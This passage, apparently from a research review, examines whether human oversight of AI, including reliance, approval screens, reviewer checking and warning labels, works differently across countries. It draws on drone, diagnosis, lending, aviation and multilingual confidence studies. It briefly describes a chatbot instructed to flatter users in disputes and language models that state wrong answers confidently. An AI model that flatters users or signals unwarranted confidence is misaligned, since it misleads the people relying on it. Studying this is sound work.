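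In this study, the group that trusted the machine least also checked it least, although researchers often assume that distrust leads people to check more. Chien and colleagues warn that intuitions about trust may not hold in other cultures. Students also agreed with more alerts when faster drones increased their workload, so someone comparing a busy office in one country with a quiet one in another could mistake the effects of time pressure for a cultural difference.

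### Trust is a poor guide to reliance

*From OECD to India* (Agrawal, Kandul and colleagues, 2023) also found differences in trust without matching differences in behaviour. It compared 302 people in India with 351 in OECD countries, a group of mostly rich democracies. Most of the OECD participants were in Europe. Participants played drone operators on rescue or counter-terrorism missions. For each decision, they had 30 seconds to weigh the number of people they might save against the chance of saving anyone. An AI advised them in one part of the game and a human expert in another.

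Compared with OECD participants, Indian participants rated the AI as less capable and the human expert as more capable. This fits poorly with the idea that AI has special authority in India. In their decisions, neither group followed the AI noticeably more or less than the human. Both groups went against the advice a little under half the time.

The decisions had no right answers, so the experiment could measure reliance but not overreliance. The Indian participants were also about ten years older on average than the OECD participants, 24% were women compared with 58%, and 81% had studied mathematics compared with 36%. The researchers adjusted for such differences when they compared trust, but not when they analysed reliance.

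Trust and behaviour can also diverge within one country. *Fact Checking Chatbot* (2024) reports an experiment in Singapore in which people saw labels from different fact-checkers. They said they trusted the government most and AI least, but they followed the AI's labels most, with an average score of 0.68, compared with 0.61 for news outlets and 0.58 for the government. A survey of trust alone would therefore have ranked the three sources in the reverse order. If respect for authority decided whose advice people took, the government's labels should have scored highest.

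### When the test is harder in one country

People take more advice when a task is hard, so people of one nationality can look deferential simply because the questions were harder for them. Schultze and Chen found this problem in what they believed was the only earlier published experiment comparing how much advice people take in different cultures, by Mercier and colleagues in 2012. Japanese students took more advice than French students and more often gave up their own answer completely. But the questions included the year Marilyn Monroe died and the year the Empire State Building was finished, and the Japanese students' first guesses were much less accurate, so they had good reason to take more advice.

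Schultze and Chen designed a task that needed no local knowledge. They asked 149 German and 142 Chinese university students to estimate the annual rainfall in 12 unnamed regions. For each region, students saw three or six imperfect measurements and wrote down an estimate. They then saw the estimate of a simulated adviser, based on separate measurements, and could revise their own. The researchers measured how far each student moved towards the adviser:

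weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A student who first wrote 1,000, saw advice of 1,200 and settled on 1,100 would have given the advice 50% weight. That was also the best average weight, because the students and the adviser had equally good information overall. Chinese students gave the advice an average weight of 44%, and German students 37%. The Chinese students more often averaged the two estimates, while the German students more often ignored the advice.

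This is a real difference in the direction that the cultural view predicts, but it is not excessive deference, because both groups gave the advice too little weight and the Chinese students came closer to the best weight. The Germans were better at adjusting the weight to how much information they and the adviser had. They gave the advice nine percentage points more weight when the adviser had six measurements instead of three, compared with five points for the Chinese students. Only the Germans gave it less weight when they had more measurements of their own. An overseer needs to tell good advice from bad, and the average weight does not measure this ability.

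Schultze and Chen found no sign that the Chinese students were better at calculating averages, but they could not rule out other explanations. Germany scores higher than China on uncertainty avoidance, and people who dislike ambiguity might remove it by ignoring a second opinion. Power distance might also have made the Chinese students work harder to please the experimenter, rather than making them respect the adviser more.

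The warning about task difficulty applies to tests of AI oversight. If a researcher showed people in rural India the meal pictures from the American experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, the participants might accept more wrong suggestions because they did not recognise the food.

### Asking for help and keeping it

An experiment shows that even the direction of a national difference can depend on when the researcher starts counting. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) asked full-time employees in Japan and the United States to write three emails to their boss in their own language. The emails asked for a favour, disagreed with a decision or refused a task. Participants wrote one email without help. For the other two, they could click a button for an AI draft, which was direct in one case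 and indirect and apologetic in the other.

Americans kept more of the AI's draft than Japanese participants did. About 94–95% of the words in the Americans' final emails came from the draft, compared with 90% for Japanese participants who received the indirect draft and 87% for those who received the direct one.

However, these figures include only people who asked for a draft both times, which 96.6% of the Japanese participants did, compared with 64.0% of the Americans. Some of the Americans who declined said they wanted to express themselves genuinely or did not trust AI with delicate matters. Counting everyone reverses the result. If those who did not ask for both drafts had used no AI text, AI text would have made up about 86% of the Japanese emails and 60% of the American ones. The true figures are somewhat higher because some people asked for one draft.

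An oversight study can make the same mistake if it examines only employees who choose to use an AI tool. Users will look very reliant in a country where sceptics avoid the tool, and less reliant in one where nearly everyone tries it, because many of those users will be doubters who edit its output.

The experiment also suggests that power distance can make people less willing to accept a machine's output. Sakai and colleagues think Japanese participants edited the direct draft more heavily because a blunt email to a superior is socially riskier in Japan. The emails had no right answers, though, so heavy use of a draft was not necessarily a mistake.

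### The direction varies, and averages hide individuals

Sakai and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which Indians accepted 25% of an AI's autocomplete suggestions and Americans accepted 19%. The comparisons between countries have mixed results.

| Countries | Task | Who relied more? | Did it measure acceptance of wrong advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Taiwan and Turkey | Finding targets | No clear difference overall; Turks were wrong more often after the first failure | Yes |
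| OECD countries and India | Rescue and counter-terrorism decisions | No clear difference | No |
| China and Germany | Estimating rainfall | Chinese students | No |
| Japan and US | Writing to a boss | Japanese asked for more drafts; Americans kept more of each | No |
| India and US | Accepting autocomplete suggestions | Indians | No |

The non-Western group shows a slight tendency to use more advice. But only the drone experiment measured how often people accepted wrong advice, which is the baseline that matters for oversight. A small difference in how much autocomplete text people accept is weak evidence of how often a loan officer would approve an incorrect credit score.

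The task can affect how much people rely on advice far more than their country does. Schultze and Chen report that the average weight of advice in published studies ranges from under 20% to almost 80% with German participants, and from 24% to 65% with Chinese ones. In their own research, the two countries differed by seven percentage points. An earlier analysis that pooled many studies found no significant link between a country's individualism and the weight people gave advice. Schultze and Chen caution that the differences among those studies could easily hide a small cultural effect.

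Even a reliable gap between countries' averages predicts little about a particular person. If the rainfall scores roughly followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen Chinese student would give advice more weight than a randomly chosen German about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In the drone experiment, country accounted for roughly 8% of the variation in initial trust. If a bank assigned extra checks to its staff by nationality, many of the checks would go to the wrong people.

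A person's knowledge of AI may be a more useful guide to who defers, though still a weak one. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea, Australia and the United States. Participants had at most ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft with obscured features belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Most then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

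Horowitz and Kahn measured each person's background in AI by combining their familiarity with it, experience of it and score on a short quiz. People with the least background had a 20% probability of switching their answer after AI advice. The probability was 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. The researchers think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do, while learning more makes them aware of its limits.

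Switching was not always a mistake, since some of the advice was right, and the statistical models explained only about 1–2% of the variation in switching. The researchers also controlled for country and did not set out to rank the nine countries. Still, the curve is another possible explanation for national differences. A country might show high reliance because many of its people have recently started using AI, and this could change within a few years as they gain experience. In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 66% of people already used AI regularly.

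### The case that culture still matters

Supporters of the cultural view can reply that these experiments tested for deference where it was least likely to appear. Many of the participants were university students or online workers, a kind of sample critics objected to in *Many Labs 2*. More importantly, power distance concerns people's relations with their superiors, and no superior in the drone or rainfall tasks wanted participants to follow the machine. Schultze and Chen accept this point about their own experiment and think power distance could well matter when advice comes from a parent or a senior colleague.

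A bank is closer to that situation. Head office chooses the scoring system, managers question officers who overrule it, and a regulator may have approved it. An officer with no particular respect for machines could still treat the score as an instruction from above.

*Reliance on AI in Augmented Strategic Decision-Making* (2026) gave 172 managers in seven countries written scenarios about strategic decisions. It compared the countries by cultural tightness, meaning how strong a society's norms are and how little it tolerates people who break them. Managers in tighter cultures relied more on AI, and their reliance rose further when the government endorsed AI.

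The result is plausible, but it rests on hypothetical decisions by an average of about 25 managers per country. Seven countries are also too few to separate the effect of tightness from that of other differences between them. The finding suggests that some people rely more on AI when their society has strict norms and an authority has approved the technology. This is a narrower claim than the one about non-Western users, because having strict norms is not the same as being outside the West.

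The institutional view could also explain this finding. In a society with strict norms, a manager who ignores a government-backed tool may face more blame if the decision goes badly.

An experiment could help show whether loan officers defer to automated advice out of learned habit or fear of blame. A bank could tell a random half of its officers that head office recommends the scoring system, promise a random half of each group that nobody will penalise them for overruling it, and count how often officers in each of the four resulting groups accept wrong scores. If the endorsement increased acceptance even among officers who believed the promise, habit would be the better explanation. If it increased acceptance only among officers who received no promise, fear of blame would be the better explanation, and the bank could reduce overreliance by changing how it treats staff who disagree with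 the system.

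## Whether human approval and checking work in other countries

A person checking a machine's work can stop a mistake only if they notice it and are willing to object. A country's culture or institutions could affect either. Few researchers have directly compared human approval across countries, so much of the evidence comes from airlines' experience and from separate trials in hospitals and banks.

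### Approving a planner's routes in three countries

Chien, Lewis and colleagues made the most direct comparison in *Influence of Culture, Transparency, Trust, and Degree of Automation on Automation Use* (2020). It came from the same sessions as their drone experiment, in which students in the United States, Taiwan and Turkey searched for targets. During the search, the students also had to keep their drones from colliding or flying through hazard areas.

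The researchers randomly divided each country's 120 students into four groups of about 30. The first group watched the map without help. For the second, a program marked predicted conflicts in red, and the students plotted the detours themselves. For the third, the program worked out a detour and lit up a button labelled "AUTO". Students could click it, steer by hand or do nothing, but the map did not mark the conflict or show the detour before they accepted it. The fourth group had both the red marks and the button.

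Only the students with a button had anything to approve, and their behaviour depended heavily on whether they could see the reason for the request.

| | Conflict not marked | Conflict marked on the map |
|---|---|---|
| Detours accepted, United States and Turkey (average) | 5.5 | 13.2 |
| Detours accepted, Taiwan (average) | 11.3 | 14.7 |
| Correlation between trust and acceptance, all countries | 0.30 | 0.09 (could be chance) |

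When the reason for a detour was hidden, Taiwanese students accepted about twice as many as students in the United States and Turkey. Marking the conflict raised acceptance in all three countries, but much more in the United States and Turkey, and the difference between countries was no longer statistically significant. Acceptance ranged from 22% of all requests among Turkish students who could not see the conflict to 79% among Taiwanese students who could.

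Trust mattered mainly when students had little other information. When the reason was hidden, trust accounted for about 20% of the variation in acceptance among Turkish students and 7% among Americans, but had no detectable link with acceptance among Taiwanese students. Chien and colleagues had predicted that Taiwanese students would accept requests they did not understand because they would see the source as authoritative. The result fits that prediction, but the researchers did not measure whether students saw the planner as an authority.

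In the other task, which was part of the same sessions, Taiwanese students agreed with the target finder's alerts no more often than the other two groups did. This makes it less likely that deferring is a general national habit. One difference between the tasks is that students could inspect the picture behind each alert, while the planner gave them nothing to inspect. National differences may therefore be largest when people have to approve something they cannot check.

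The planner was also nearly always right, which limits what the experiment can show about catching errors. About 10% of its conflict warnings were false alarms, but it never missed a conflict and its detours always worked. A student who accepted every request would have prevented all collisions between drones and caused a few unnecessary detours. Accepting was the right choice about nine times in ten, although Chien and colleagues describe the Taiwanese students' behaviour as automation bias. Students who did nothing when the button lit up were more often relying too little on the planner than catching its mistakes.

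Students rejected detours for different reasons. American students more often steered by hand, but their drones spent no more time dangerously close together than Taiwanese students' drones did. Turkish students' drones did spend more time too close together. This difference between countries was no longer significant when students had both the marks and the button. This is some evidence that well-informed approvers can be similarly safe in different countries, at least when the machine is reliable.

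However, students who had the marks let their drones spend more time in hazard areas than students who had no help. The researchers think the marked collisions drew students' attention away from the hazards. A bank could face a similar problem if an approval screen highlighted one kind of risk and loan officers stopped looking for others.

The three groups differed in more than nationality. The American students studied information science, while the others studied business. The Turkish students used computers for about 18 hours a week, compared with 25 for the Americans and 31 for the Taiwanese. The published significance levels for trust also match 60 observations per country instead of 30, apparently because the analysis counted each student's two sessions separately. The same student's two sessions are not independent, so the evidence is weaker than it appears, and the link between trust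 and acceptance among the Americans could well be due to chance.

Chien and colleagues suggest that introducing driverless cars without steering wheels might be unwise in honour cultures, but students at one Turkish university are weak evidence for such a broad claim. Their more modest suggestion, to show people the reason for a request, has better support, although the experiment mostly showed that giving reasons made people agree more often.

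### Teaching junior crew to challenge a captain

Airlines have long experience of exporting crew resource management, a safeguard that depends on people objecting. This training teaches flight crews to share information, check one another's actions and raise concerns, including with the captain. It began in the United States in the early 1980s, after NASA found that pilot error played a part in most air crashes.

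In a crew that follows the training, a first officer who notices bad weather at the destination says so early, and the crew may load more fuel and choose another alternate airport. If someone makes a mistake, such as entering a wrong setting, another crew member should catch it while cross-checking and point it out. The captain still decides, but the design fails if the junior pilot stays silent or the captain does not listen.

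Helmreich, Wilhelm and colleagues at the University of Texas studied crew resource management training for many years. In *Culture, Error, and Crew Resource Management*, they describe it as successful in American and other Western cockpits, though some pilots there did not accept it. One told a seminar that "checklists are for the lame and weak". The team saw the programmes become less effective when airlines applied them "mindlessly" to pilots outside the West.

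Power distance, the degree to which people accept unequal power, could explain this. In the team's surveys of pilots from 22 nations, pilots from Morocco, the Philippines, Taiwan and Brazil accepted unequal power the most, and those from Ireland, Denmark and Norway the least. Americans were also near the low end. A junior pilot who believes that subordinates should not question a superior may find it hard to follow the training.

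However, the training was also less effective with flight attendants, maintenance staff, and workers in nuclear plants and oil refineries. Nationality does not explain those cases. A programme designed for one group may work less well with any other group, even in the same country, until someone adapts it.

The researchers responded by studying national cultures, so that airlines could tailor the training, and by looking for a goal that pilots everywhere would share. They settled on managing error, which meant teaching crews that mistakes are inevitable and that finding them is part of the job. Under this approach, a first officer who speaks up is doing a required check, which may be easier than telling a superior that he is wrong.

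Surveys by Helmreich and colleagues suggest another way to adapt the training. Pilots from Taiwan and the Philippines scored high on power distance but also on respect for written rules. If a procedure requires the junior pilot to call out a problem, respect for rules may help overcome reluctance to challenge a superior. Helmreich and colleagues did not test this idea. A bank could try something similar by requiring loan officers to record one reason to doubt each recommendation, although staff might start to do this without thinking.

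Employers can matter as much as nationality. At one airline, 68% of pilots believed that management would act on their safety suggestions, compared with 19% at another. Most pilots at the second airline therefore had little reason to report a concern, whatever their country's attitude to authority.

*Cockpit Culture Clash* (Pierobon, 2026) describes a crash that shows how the design can fail. In 2010 an Air India Express jet crashed while landing, killing 158 of the 166 on board. Official investigators found that the Indian first officer tried to persuade the British captain to abandon the approach but was not assertive enough, and that the captain ignored the warning. They attributed this to both the captain's authoritative style and the first officer's wish to avoid conflict. Better detection alone would not have helped, because the first officer had noticed the error.

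Airlines still disagree about how much of the training should cover culture. Avion Express, whose pilots come from about 50 countries, discusses cultural differences in its yearly courses. A training manager at Air New Zealand told Pierobon that the airline focuses on awareness and teamwork, and that most of its few incidents with a multicultural element had other important causes. An instructor recommended assessing what pilots visibly do, such as whether they speak up, instead of teaching them about national cultures.

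This history is useful for generating ideas but weak evidence about effects. Helmreich and colleagues give no figures for how much less effective the training was abroad, and Pierobon reports the opinions of people who run it. Nobody randomly assigned airlines to the American version or an adapted one. Aircraft, regulation and pilot recruitment also changed over the same decades, so it would be hard to isolate the training's effect using accident records.

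Challenging a machine also differs from challenging a captain, because a credit scoring system can't take offence, although the manager who chose it can. Helmreich and colleagues also found that pilots from cultures with high power distance were more positive about automation and more inclined to use it in all circumstances. They suggested that these pilots may treat the computer as a senior crew member whom nobody should question. But in the drone experiment, Turkish students accepted the fewest detours, even though their country had the highest power distance score.

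### Doctors with AI in Pakistan, the United States and Europe

Trials with doctors come closer to testing how people approve real AI output. However, each of the main trials took place in a single country, and some measured whether AI helps doctors while others measured what happens when the AI is wrong.

Researchers in Pakistan have done both, each time with doctors who had received AI training. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* compared doctors who could consult a language model with doctors who had only their usual resources, such as reference works. The doctors had 75 minutes to work through up to six written cases, and experts graded their reasoning. Fifty-eight doctors completed the trial.

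The other Pakistani trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave all 44 doctors access to recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of them, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations in three of the six cases. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could ignore the AI, but about 70% in both groups consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors.

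*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an American trial that resembles the first of these. Fifty doctors worked through written cases, some with GPT-4 and some without. The researchers did not insert errors into GPT-4's answers, so the trial cannot show whether American doctors resist wrong advice better than Pakistani ones.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes two European experiments on wrong AI output. In one, ten British specialists read breast scans with and without AI prompts, including scans on which the AI had missed a cancer. In the other, a German-led team showed 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

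| Setting | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan, 58 trained doctors | With AI or without | Score of 71% with AI, 43% without |
| United States, 50 doctors | With AI or without | Score of 76% with AI, 74% without |
| Pakistan, 44 trained doctors | AI with inserted errors or error-free AI | Score of 73% with errors, 85% without |
| Britain, 10 scan readers | With AI or without, where the AI missed the cancer | 39% of cancers found with AI, 71% without |
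| German-led, 27 radiologists | Wrong suggestions or correct ones | 20–46% of scans rated correctly with wrong suggestions, 80–82% with correct ones |

AI raised scores far more in Pakistan than in the United States, but this may have little to do with attitudes to machines. Without AI, the Pakistani doctors scored 43% and the Americans 74%, so the Pakistanis had much more room to improve. They had also received AI training, which the American trial did not test. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that AI suggestions helped less experienced doctors but not specialists. Differences in experience, or in the difficulty of the cases, could explain why scores rose more in Pakistan.

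Doctors in both trials lost accuracy by not using good advice from the AI, rather than by accepting whatever it told them. In the American trial, the AI alone scored 92%, well above the doctors who could consult it. In the Pakistani trial, the AI alone scored 11.5 percentage points higher than the doctors who used it.

Bad advice could still mislead the doctors. In the Pakistani trial with inserted errors, the adjusted difference between the groups was 14 percentage points across all six cases. Only three cases contained errors, so if the groups did equally well on the other three, bad advice lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases with errors. That average includes doctors who never consulted the AI, so the drop was probably larger among those who did.

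The British and German-led experiments found larger drops. But reading a scan differs from reasoning through a written case, and the radiologists saw a suggestion for every scan, so the larger drops don't show that European doctors are more deferential than Pakistani ones. In the German-led experiment, more experienced radiologists were less affected, but the effect didn't disappear. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists rated 20% of scans correctly and the most experienced 46%.

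Sánchez points out that the trial with inserted errors included no untrained doctors, so it shows that training did not prevent the problem but not whether training reduced it. The trial also had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether a flawed system is better than none. Other Pakistani doctors scored 43% without AI, compared with 73% for the group given flawed advice, but these scores come from separate trials, possibly with different cases, and half of the advice in the flawed group was sound.

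Sánchez also cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed doctors' accuracy to a similar extent whether it came from an AI or a human expert. If that is typical, some of what researchers call automation bias is a general difficulty with judging advice, and a hospital would not solve it by persuading staff to be more sceptical of machines.

Human checking seems to work better when people can check a machine's output quickly. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, radiologists supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the screening correctly cleared, was the same in both groups. The trial measured the combined performance of people and AI, so it cannot show how often radiologists caught the AI's mistakes. Sánchez suggests that AI helps with tasks like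 this because a doctor can inspect the flagged area with little effort, while checking a written diagnosis takes nearly as much work as making one. No trial has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the drone experiment, in which a visible reason mattered more than nationality.

People who review one case at a time can miss failures that show up only across many cases. Hundreds of American hospitals used a tool that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Outside researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor who dismissed one false alert could not tell from it how often the tool was wrong. A hospital abroad that buys such a tool has the same problem, and the tool may also perform differently on its patients. Sánchez writes that Latin American health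 systems usually import these tools without local clinical evaluation, and found no study from the region that compared doctors with and without AI or measured how they relied on it.

### Lending and hiring in Italy and Germany

If human approval is weak in Western workplaces too, as Green argues, poor results elsewhere would not need a cultural explanation. The European Commission's research centre tested this with 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany, whose jobs resemble those of the bank's loan officers. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

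The applicants were real people who had completed a task beforehand. Those in the hiring part had five minutes to do as many sums as possible. In the lending part, each applicant received a loan that tripled in value and chose how much to pay back. The professionals then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done, so they had a reason to judge carefully.

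The researchers randomly assigned the professionals to work alone, with a "fair" AI or with a "generic" one. The generic AI used gender and nationality in its grades and favoured men and Germans, while the fair AI did not use either characteristic. Each professional saw how the AI weighed the applicants' characteristics, and the researchers warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

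The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, and they did not follow either very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned more by following the AI every time. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

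People can reject much of an AI's advice and still pass on its bias. Professionals working alone somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italian applicants.

Suppose an overseer follows an AI on a random fifth of decisions and ignores it on the rest. About a fifth of the AI's bias then reaches the final decisions, along with a fifth of its accuracy. To stop the bias, the overseer would have to specifically reject the discriminatory recommendations, and a low acceptance rate does not show that the overseer is doing this.

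German and Italian overseers also preferred applicants of their own nationality, and this preference influenced their choices about as much with either AI as with none. The same approval step can therefore push decisions in different directions in different countries, even if the AI and the screen are identical, because it relies on the prejudices of local staff as well as their judgement.

Interviews with 13 of the participants suggest that the workplace influenced their decisions. They saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even when those conflicted with their own idea of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. These problems come from working conditions that an employer can address, and they could arise as easily in a bank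 in Nairobi as in one in Milan.

The experiment supports Green's view that approval can fail in the West, but it did not test whether people approve wrong answers. The generic AI discriminated, but it predicted performance slightly better than the fair one, and the professionals' pay gave them a reason to follow it. The choices were also simpler than real ones, since each applicant was described by six characteristics. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend monitoring the outcomes of decisions instead of relying on individual overseers. EU Policy Lab, the Commission team behind the work, similarly called in 2025 for "going beyond only 'Human' checks".

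### When reviewers adopt wrong answers

In two recent studies, the reviewers' only task was to get the answer right. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested people's knowledge and their ability to check facts, read long documents and detect deception. More than 420 people took part through Prolific, a website for paid studies. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered the same questions.

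The AI answered 68.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 49.9% for the people's majority answer. The people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect method of choosing between them would have raised accuracy only to about 78%. The best method the researchers tried, which relied on how confident the AI and the people were, reached 69.3%. The AI was often as confident when wrong as when right, so its confidence was a poor guide to which answers a person should check.

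For questions on which the AI was least confident, the researchers then showed people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. Almost all of the reliable improvement came on questions the AI had answered correctly, where accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points. On questions the AI got wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance, so the reviewers got better at accepting correct answers but not clearly better at catching wrong ones.

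A new approval screen at a bank may raise the share of correct decisions only because loan officers copy an accurate AI system's recommendations more often.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a design that did better. Their reviewers judged whether AI-written sentences were accurate. A separate AI searched the web, picked out evidence, reasoned about it and gave a verdict. The researchers accepted that verdict when the AI was confident and sent the remaining 280 of 1,918 sentences to people. On those sentences, people working without help were right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI.

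Reviewers relied too much on the AI when the screen showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. When the screen showed only the search results and selected evidence, they did better where the AI was right and no worse where it was wrong. This arrangement reached 91.3% accuracy over the whole set, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone.

The result counts against the most pessimistic reading of Green, since some forms of human checking do improve accuracy. It also fits the drone and breast scan cases, where people had something they could inspect themselves. But the same screen could work well in Germany and poorly in Kenya if fewer Kenyan applicants have payslips for a loan officer to inspect.

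Showing the evidence to Jain and colleagues' reviewers stopped helping as they gained practice, and the screens that pushed them towards a verdict became harmful. A bank that tests an approval screen on new staff for one afternoon may therefore learn little about how they will use it a few months later.

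## Whether warnings and expressions of uncertainty work in other countries

A warning is one of the cheapest safeguards to introduce in another country. A bank can add a line under every AI recommendation saying that the system can make mistakes, and translate it for each country where it has branches. The warning works only if a loan officer notices it, understands it, believes that it applies to the loan application being reviewed and then acts differently. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) describes a similar sequence from earlier research on warnings.

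Language or setting can cause any of these steps to fail. An officer who has seen the same line on four hundred files may stop noticing it. A translated phrase can be grammatical and still suggest more or less doubt than the original. An officer who understands the line may assume that head office would never have bought a system that makes many mistakes. Another may believe the line but have no payslips to check the score against, or expect trouble for overruling the score.

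The losses at each step compound. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of officers get past each of the four steps. The warning then changes what 41% of them do. If a poor translation means that only half of the officers in another country understand the warning, and nothing else differs, the share falls to 26%. A researcher who measured only the final behaviour might blame the country's culture for a problem that a better translation would fix.

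### "AI can make mistakes"

Telling people that a chatbot is a machine may add little, because most already know. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 97.8% of people who saw an AI label before a chat remembered it, but 98% of those who saw no label also knew they had talked to an AI chatbot. Another group saw a notice that the chatbot intended to persuade them. Only 79.1% remembered the notice, yet it made the chatbot less persuasive. A warning may work better when it tells people something they don't know, and what people already know could differ between countries.

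*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment that recruited 2,800 people online. Those who had been in a personal dispute talked to a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's actions as justified. Some participants saw a banner above the chat warning that the chatbot was sycophantic, and others saw one that also described the harm sycophancy can do. The warnings changed what people thought of the chatbot but not its influence on them.

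One of the few direct tests outside the United States comes from Turkey. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, ran a randomised trial in which medical students used ChatGPT to work out diagnoses and only some of them saw the standard warning. The warning made no difference to whether students took ChatGPT's advice. Because the trial measured this, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists it among studies of reliance.

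This is useful evidence about the ChatGPT warning, but weak evidence that the warning works worse in Turkey than elsewhere. Similar banners also failed to reduce the sycophantic chatbot's influence, so general warnings may have little effect anywhere. To show a difference between countries, researchers would have to find one where the ChatGPT warning works.

Some readers may even take a warning as a reason for confidence. One respondent to Todkar's survey felt more confident because the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits. The survey had only 52 respondents, most of them highly educated, and its author was still at school. It is more useful as a lesson in method. Todkar asked people to rate how much the disclaimer had influenced them, from 1 to 5. The average was 3.26 among those who saw a banner at the top of the text and 3.12 among those who saw no disclaimer. People evidently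 cannot report reliably whether a warning has affected them, so researchers have to observe what they do.

Even recent studies often don't test whether warnings and expressions of uncertainty work in other countries. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) examined ways for a chatbot to show how factual its answers are. All three of its studies recruited people in the United States, and the experiment measured their impressions of static screenshots.

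### How Americans read confident and hesitant answers

A chatbot can also put the warning in the answer itself by writing "I'm not sure, but maybe" before a doubtful claim. This avoids some of the weakness of a standard disclaimer because the wording can change with each answer. This warning works only if the chatbot hedges when it is likely to be wrong and the reader takes the hedge as a sign of doubt.

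*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested how readers respond to an AI's wording. 25 people in the United States saw 106 questions about the capitals of countries, chosen so that few would know the answers. Below each question, they saw the beginning of a reply from an AI called Marvin, such as "I think it's...", without the answer. Participants chose whether to rely on Marvin or look up the answer later, so their choices depended mainly on the wording.

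Readers relied on an answer nearly 90% of the time, whether it opened confidently or plainly, as in "The answer is...". After a hedge, they looked up the answer about 90% of the time. Readers therefore took the absence of a hedge as a sign of confidence. This is a problem because the nine AI models that Zhou and colleagues tested seldom expressed doubt unless asked. When the models were asked to express their confidence, 47% of their confident answers were wrong. Those models date from 2023, so the error rate is out of date, but a newer chatbot that states a wrong answer plainly creates the same problem.

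Three more groups of 25 people played 50 rounds for points and found out after each round whether they had chosen well. Relying on a correct answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking up the answer left the score unchanged. When Marvin's wording matched its accuracy, people learned the pattern within about 20 rounds. After that, they relied on 99% of confident answers and about 1% of hesitant ones.

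For another group, Marvin gave five confident wrong answers during the first 20 rounds and then became reliable. These people made the right choice in 86% of the later rounds, compared with 98% in the group for which Marvin had at first hedged correct answers. Early overconfidence harmed later choices more than early hesitation did, and it also made people slightly more willing to rely on hedged answers. The results probably make learning look easier than it is, because the researchers excluded the worst-performing fifth of participants to remove people who were not trying.

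Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their results give a "narrow and U.S.-centric view". People in other countries use hedges differently, and all the phrases in the experiment were in English.

### The same hedge in another language

A year later, the follow-up *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) covered English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. The researchers gave three AI models the same 7,494 multiple-choice questions in each language and asked the models to express their confidence in words. Speakers of each language then rated the phrases as weak, moderate or strong, and software trained on those ratings classified the phrases from two of the models.

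The models broadly matched how speakers of each language express confidence. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, used phrases expressing strong confidence in 42% of its English answers, 53% of its German ones and 80% of its Mandarin ones. In Japanese, 59% of its phrases about confidence were weak.

To measure how people respond, the researchers recruited people fluent in English and one of the other languages, 45 for each language pair. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in each of their two languages, again with only the opening words of the AI's reply. The researchers left Mandarin out of this test because the models hardly ever hedged in it.

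| | English | French | German | Japanese | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's confident answers that were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% | 18% |
| Confident openings that people relied on | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% | Not tested |
| Risk of relying on a confident wrong answer, GPT-4o | 7% | 9% | 10% | 12% | Not tested |
| The same risk, Llama 3.1 8B (a small Meta model) | 25% | 34% | 48% | 55% | Not tested |

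Rathi and colleagues calculated the risk by multiplying two shares:

risk = share of confident answers that are wrong × share of confident answers people rely on

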